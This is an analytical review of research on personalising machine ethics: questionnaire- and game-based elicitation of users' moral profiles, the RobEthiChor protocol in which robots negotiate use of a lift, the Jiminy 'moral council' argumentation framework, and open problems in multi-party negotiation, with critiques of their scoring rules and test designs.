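A user's answers about 13 situations are of little use to software that will face other situations. Donati and colleagues proposed in 2024 to turn the answers into dispositions, like the generosity of car A's passenger. In the fruit case, the triggers include the ripe fruit, the open gate and the absence of witnesses. If a respondent would take some fruit and says that the law mattered little to her decision, the software records a disposition to defy the law. It then predicts the same tendency in every situation that involves the same reason. There are 16 categories of situation, because each of four reasons may or may not be involved.

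These categories are very broad. Helping a clerk for ten minutes and lending a stranger a month's wages both involve consequences for others, but many people would do only the first.

The method also has to discard answers that make no sense. If the respondent would take the fruit but says that respect for the law weighed heavily, the 2024 model treats her answer as unsound and records nothing. Donati and colleagues assign this check to an "oracle", a function they assume exists and leave for later work to build. But her answer could be sincere. A law-abiding person who was very hungry could give the law a lot of weight and still take the fruit because her hunger mattered more.

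The 2026 paper replaces the oracle with a calculation. The designers of a situation rate each possible action on four scales: consequences for others, consequences for oneself, compliance with social norms, and compliance with personal experience. They might rate taking the fruit at 1, 4, 1 and 3. Suppose a respondent would take it and rates it 1, 5, 1 and 5. The software adds up the smaller number from each pair, which gives 9, and the larger number from each pair, which gives 12, then divides 9 by 12 to get 0.75. If the designers require more than 0.7, the answer counts as consistent and becomes a disposition, meaning that when the actions available in such a setting have the designers' ratings, this person picks the one rated 1, 4, 1 and 3.

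Because the disposition refers to ratings instead of fruit, it can apply in other settings. In Donati and colleagues' example, a digital assistant interacts with a queue system and must decide whether to swap its user's place with that of a person in a wheelchair. It looks for a stored disposition from a similar setting with similarly rated options, and chooses the action that best matches it. The authors leave the exact matching rule to whoever builds the assistant.

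The arithmetic gives designers considerable power over whose ethics the software records. Someone who agrees with them about the fruit in every other respect, but lives where picking it is accepted, would rate compliance with norms at 5 instead of 1. The sums would then be 9 and 13 and the result 0.69, so the software would discard her answer. The 2026 paper notes that many communities accept such picking, and it allows for ratings tailored to individuals. But to tailor them, the software would need to know something about a person's moral outlook before it could interpret her answers, and the questionnaire is meant to discover that outlook.

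The authors also acknowledge that the 2023 questionnaire's four reasons may be too coarse, and that words such as "messy" and "steal" bias the descriptions. They changed "steal some" to "grab one", which could matter a lot in a case where 86% of respondents had refused. They also accept that people will reveal preferences that are illegal to act on. They argue that systems would block those preferences, but that recording them still makes the profile more realistic.

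### A game and a language model

Inverardi has meanwhile tried a method that doesn't use numerical ratings. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) argue that people often can't state their values and discover them only when a situation forces a choice. They split ten people, aged 21 to 66, into two groups to play a role-playing game about online privacy and phishing. The players appeared as themselves, kept diaries, and afterwards compared the game with their own lives. ChatGPT, instructed to work as an anthropologist, used this material to write a description of each player's moral outlook.

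A few days later, the players answered ten new yes/no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer for a 50% discount at a café. ChatGPT used the portraits to predict their answers and got 81% right. It got 68% right without the anthropological instructions, and 51% without either those instructions or a description of the game.

This is the most direct test of prediction in the group's work on profiles, because the questions were new and were about choices rather than traits. It is also very small, with 100 answers from ten people. De Ninno and colleagues compare the three versions of ChatGPT with one another, but not with a baseline of guessing the most common answer for everyone. If eight of the ten players agreed on a typical question, that baseline would score 80%.

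The portraits failed most clearly for a player with a background in law enforcement, who spoke confidently about online security and often swayed the group. When the game became uncertain, the player let the others decide, so the researchers never saw this expertise tested. In the questionnaire, the player chose to scan the café's QR code without checking where it came from. ChatGPT got six of this player's ten answers right.

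The game may also have changed what it was meant to measure. One player had always used public Wi-Fi without concern and learned during the session that it was risky. A profile from the day before would have described a less cautious person. The method also takes a lot of time from both players and researchers. The groups played for 84 and 126 minutes under a researcher's guidance and then held a discussion. De Ninno and colleagues suggest that conversational agents could take over some of the researcher's work.

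## Who has cited the paper, and the negotiating robots that followed

Members of the original team still cite the 2019 article, but for different purposes. In the abstract of her invited talk, Inverardi cites it as a source for EXOSOUL's approach. In her chapter, *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, she credits it with "initial results on design principles to empower the user", which is generous because the article sets out a research agenda. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, mention it only in passing, as one of three works on the need for several disciplines to help identify people's values.

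Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) take more from it in *RobEthiChor*, a preprint later published in the 2026 volume of the Journal of Systems and Software. They cite it three times, most importantly for the idea of personalised software connectors that reflect a user's moral values. The other two citations are brief. One is in a list of works on building human values into software, and the other supports the remark that people in separate self-driving cars can't settle a dispute by talking. Memon, Filippone and Scoccia are colleagues from L'Aquila and the city's Gran Sasso Science Institute, and Autili and Inverardi are co-authors.

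At least one of the original five researchers contributed to each of these works. None of the works reports independent criticism or adoption of the proposal, in AI safety and alignment research or anywhere else. The citations are evidence that the research has continued, but not that it has persuaded people outside the group.

### A contest over a lift

RobEthiChor is the most developed system in this line of work. It addresses a question from the parking dispute: what should two machines do when their users want the same thing but have different ethics? It takes ethical profiles as given, whether they come from questionnaires or elsewhere.

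In the main example, two robots are each taking a passenger in a wheelchair through an airport, and both need the same lift, which has room for only one wheelchair and its robot. Robot A is helping Alice, an athlete with an injured leg. Robot B is helping Bob, who is elderly and late for a flight whose gate has just changed. Both passengers have used a phone app to send their robots an ethical profile and select the conditions that apply to them, such as "injured" or "elderly".

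The profile is a list of graded dispositions, such as giving precedence to injured people. The grades depend on the context, which includes the location and the flight time. Alice gives injured people a 3 in an airport and a 4 in a hospital. In the airport she gives elderly people a 2 and people in an emergency a 5. The passengers' conditions, called their "status" in the software, determine which grades count in a particular dispute.

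An offer names the task a robot wants to perform, here taking the lift, and discloses some of its user's conditions. The robot discloses one condition in its first offer and adds another in each later one. The receiving robot adds up its own user's grades for the conditions in the offer. It then uses the same grades to score all of its own user's conditions, and accepts only if the offer scores higher. The contest runs as follows:

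1. Robot B discloses that Bob is elderly, which is worth 2 by Alice's grades. Her own conditions, the injury and a fear of flying, are worth 4, so robot A refuses.
2. Robot A discloses Alice's injury. Robot B refuses because Bob's flight is about to leave.
3. Robot B discloses that Bob is elderly and in an emergency. By Alice's grades this is worth 2 + 5 = 7, which is more than 4, so robot A accepts and Bob takes the lift.

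Robot A doesn't receive Bob's grades or need them. The design's most attractive feature is that whoever gives way does so by their own standards, not by a ranking of needs imposed on both passengers.

If a robot has no more conditions to disclose, it sends empty offers while the other discloses its remaining ones. Once both have run out, they stop and follow a built-in rule such as first come, first served. An emergency or the operator's own priorities can also override the negotiation at any point. The robots delete the passengers' information afterwards, but a failed negotiation reveals the most, because both robots have disclosed every condition their users allowed them to use without affecting who goes first.

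RobEthiChor sits on top of a robot's ordinary controller, which calls it only when two robots need the same resource. The ethical actuator in the 2019 design would intercept a much wider range of decisions. EXOSOUL would also have to persuade producers to cooperate, whereas RobEthiChor's scenario takes that cooperation for granted because one imaginary company makes the two robots and the app.

### What the scoring rule leaves out

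Alice's grades apply to her own conditions as well as to Bob's, so she can't express a wish to always let another injured person go first. If she gives injury a higher grade, she strengthens her own claim by the same amount when she is injured too. Two passengers whose only condition is an injury always tie, and the robots treat a tie as a refusal. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* and defend it as a single standard for everyone that avoids both egoism and altruism. That is a reasonable moral position, but the designers chose it, and many users might want to be more generous or more selfish than it allows.

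Adding the scores causes another problem. In the airport, Alice gives a 2 to people travelling with a pet, so an elderly passenger with a pet scores 4 and goes ahead of someone with only an injury, who scores 3, even though Alice ranks injury above both age and pets. She may not have meant two minor considerations to outweigh a more serious one, and the profile doesn't record whether she did.

The rule resolves the deadlock between two generous people, but arbitrarily. Suppose an elderly passenger gives injured people a 5 and elderly people a 1, while an injured passenger does the reverse. Each robot would accept the other's first offer, so the passenger whose robot speaks first gets the lift.

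Memon and colleagues describe their calculation as utilitarian, meaning it seeks the greatest good for the greatest number. But a utilitarian would add up how much each passenger would lose by waiting. The robot measures neither loss, and relies entirely on how one passenger grades various kinds of need.

### Tests with ten invented people

Memon and colleagues installed the software on two TurtleBot 4 robots. They invented ten people and gave each a set of conditions and separate grades for an airport and a hospital. One researcher worked out by hand how every negotiation should end, and another checked these predictions independently. The robots negotiated four times for each of the 45 possible pairs of people in each setting, or 360 times in all.

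Every result matched the prediction. The robots reached agreement in 140 of the 180 airport runs (77.8%) and 132 of the 180 hospital runs (73.3%), which is why the abstract gives the rate as "more than 73%". Each pair produced the same result all four times, so 35 of the 45 pairs agreed in the airport and 33 in the hospital. It made no difference which robot spoke first, which suggests that no pair was generous in the way that makes the order matter. Sixteen pairs had different results in the two settings. A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average and 1.07 seconds at most.

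Alice and Bob were among the ten, but the tests didn't reproduce the story about the lift. In the airport test, neither was willing to give way and the robots reached no agreement. In the hospital, where the robots met in a narrow corridor, Alice went first because Bob's profile favoured people with injuries or medical needs.

The researchers also generated random users with much longer profiles, of up to 300 dispositions. Negotiation time depended on how many conditions were true of each user, because each one can add another exchange of messages. The length of the profile hardly affected it. With about 25 true conditions, negotiations on the robots averaged 2.96 seconds for profiles of 25 dispositions, 2.69 seconds for 50 and 2.74 seconds for 100. With 100 true conditions, the average rose to 11.5 seconds, or 6.25 seconds if a separate computer did the negotiating.

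Real users are unlikely to have so many relevant conditions, and the ten invented people had at most eight each, so speed is not a serious obstacle in disputes over lifts and corridors. Memon and colleagues suggest disclosing several conditions at once to save time in extreme cases, though this would reveal more than the minimum.

### What the robots' agreement means

The software gave the predicted result in all 360 runs, including the 88 that ended without agreement, so the agreement rate does not measure how well it worked. If the researchers had invented more selfish people, the robots would have agreed less often while working just as well. Memon and colleagues add that the narrow 1-to-5 scale may have reduced the number of agreements by keeping the scores close together.

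An agreement means that one robot calculated from its user's grades that the other user had the stronger claim, whether or not its own user agreed. The researchers derived their predictions from the same profiles that the robots used, so the match shows only that the program follows the profiles correctly, not that the profiles capture anybody's ethics. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no profiles from real users, and they plan social experiments to find out whether people accept the approach.

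Those experiments will face the same difficulty as the group's questionnaires, which either predicted behaviour poorly or were never tested as predictors. Even a robot that negotiates flawlessly will make the wrong choice about giving up its user's place if her profile is wrong. Asking Alice afterwards whether she would have let Bob go first would be a better test than comparing the robot's answer with a researcher's.

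The tests also don't show how much difference the negotiation makes. If both robots are equally likely to reach the lift first, a first-come rule would pick the negotiated winner half the time anyway. The robots agreed in about 76% of runs, so negotiation would change who goes first in about 38% of contests. In the 24% without agreement, the users' ethics would have no effect and the lift would go to whoever arrived first, under the same rule that frustrated the user in Inverardi's queue.

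### A moral council inside one machine

In her chapter, Inverardi cites both the 2019 article and another proposal as steps towards protecting human dignity. In the other proposal, *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) describe a "moral council" inside a single machine, named after the cricket who advises Pinocchio. The council has a software representative for each stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer and the legal system. Each representative contributes norms and the values behind them, and the machine has to combine these into a decision.

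Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The software turns the stakeholders' norms into arguments and records which arguments attack which:

- The family argues that the house should tell the parents and that, once they know, it should not tell the police.
- The manufacturer argues against reporting customers to the police unless the law requires it.
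- The law requires the house to tell the police about illegal behaviour.
- The teenager argues that smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal behaviour, but the house has observed that the purpose is recreational, which defeats this argument.

The software then looks for the largest sets of arguments that don't attack one another and can counter every attack from outside the set. It finds two, one with the legal argument for telling the police and the other with the family's and the manufacturer's arguments against it. Both include the observation about recreational use.

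The software chooses between the two sets using a ranking of values that somebody has supplied. In the example, legality comes first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and health. The researchers consider two rules for comparing the sets. Under one, a set wins if, for every value in the other set, it has a value ranked at least as high. Legality outranks everything in the family's and manufacturer's set, so the house calls the police. Under the other rule, both sets remain acceptable and the choice stays open.

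"Moral agreement" is an odd name for the first result, since two of the three stakeholders argued against it. In RobEthiChor, a robot gives way only if its own user's grades favour the other person. Jiminy has no such safeguard, and its result depends heavily on who ranks the values. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply rankings when they approve a system for sale, although users might set their own for systems that can't do much harm. They name two main challenges for future research: choosing the ranking and keeping the process fair among stakeholders, since someone who writes norms after seeing everyone else's may have an advantage.

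Jiminy's decisions are easier to explain. The house can show the family which argument won, which arguments attacked it and why those failed, whereas RobEthiChor decides by comparing two sums. Jiminy also treats the law and the manufacturer as parties to the dispute. RobEthiChor's robots negotiate only over users' preferences and treat the law as a limit on what they may do. That is safer if the law is clear, but it leaves no way to argue about whether a law applies, as the teenager does.

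Memon and colleagues count Jiminy among systems that follow ethical principles set by their designers. This is a little unfair, because the family supplies norms of its own. Their criticism that the proposal lacks a concrete implementation for robots is stronger. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) is more favourable, arguing that separating the stakeholders makes the machine's norms more flexible and modular. It describes a procedure in which Jiminy first examines how the arguments relate and then combines the stakeholders' norms. Jiminy uses rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the situation only if both steps fail.

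### More than two people

RobEthiChor handles two robots with one user each. In their February 2026 paper, Autili and colleagues describe what remains unsolved beyond that case, using the example of a drone that monitors the environment. If it flies more often, it collects better data but disturbs more wildlife and intrudes more on the people living below. The operator, the residents and conservation agencies may want different things, and what they find acceptable can change with the season or the place.

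The paper identifies three challenges. The first is what it calls ethical uncertainty. Even if residents state clearly that they want privacy, there may be no single correct interpretation of how high the drone should fly or how detailed its pictures may be. The second is that conflicting values may have no common measure. The third is negotiating among many parties over several values at once without reducing everything to one score. RobEthiChor, an earlier method by Autili and colleagues, can't meet this third challenge because it adds up grades into a single score.

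They also ask how to represent people whom a decision affects but who take no part in the negotiation. The residents under the drone may have no app or profile, and the wildlife has neither. The lift example has a simpler version of the problem, because a person waiting there without a robot has no part in the exchange between Alice's robot and Bob's. They offer no solution. They recommend that designers specify how a system should acquire and revise ethical preferences, instead of fixing them in advance, and ask how to do so without letting people manipulate the system.

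In June 2026, Reichert and colleagues criticised an earlier negotiation method, listed in their references as RobEthiChor, for being limited to two parties. Memon and Autili helped to write both papers, so the criticism is not independent.

Their own system concerns a single robot that is interrupted while helping someone. In the example, the robot is helping Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a toilet, when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to a pharmacy. The robot negotiates with itself, taking each person's side in turn. By Alice's grades, Bob's age is worth 2 and her own conditions are worth 7, so the robot rejects his request on her behalf. It then considers Alice's child from Bob's side. Bob gives people with small children a 5 and elderly people a 4, so the robot keeps helping Alice.

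The researchers tested 45 pairs of fictional users in simulation, with each person taking a turn as the one who interrupts. All 90 results matched predictions made by hand. Decisions took between about 1 and 1.6 seconds, and most of that time went to starting up the software for the second user. The system checks some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass to confirm that someone's flight is about to leave. Otherwise it assumes that users cooperate, and the researchers leave deliberate deception to future work.

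This design is further from the 2019 proposal, which the paper doesn't cite. The service provider's robot, rather than each person's own software, holds both people's profiles and argues for each of them, so both have to trust the provider to represent them fairly and to delete their data.

The abstract announces support for negotiation among several users, but the tests involved only pairs. Reichert and colleagues propose to handle larger groups by running several two-person negotiations and combining the results under a policy that they have yet to design. That policy will be hard to write, because the results can form a circle. Suppose an elderly passenger, an injured one and one in a hurry all want the same robot:

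| Passenger | Ranks highest | Ranks second | Ranks lowest | Gives way to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | Injured people | Elderly people | People in a hurry | The injured passenger |
| Injured | People in a hurry | Injured people | Elderly people | The passenger in a hurry |
| In a hurry | Elderly people | People in a hurry | Injured people | The elderly passenger |

Each two-person negotiation ends in agreement, but the agreements form a circle in which every passenger gives way to another, so nobody can go first. The policy would have to choose someone, and that passenger would be served ahead of a person whom their own profile puts first.
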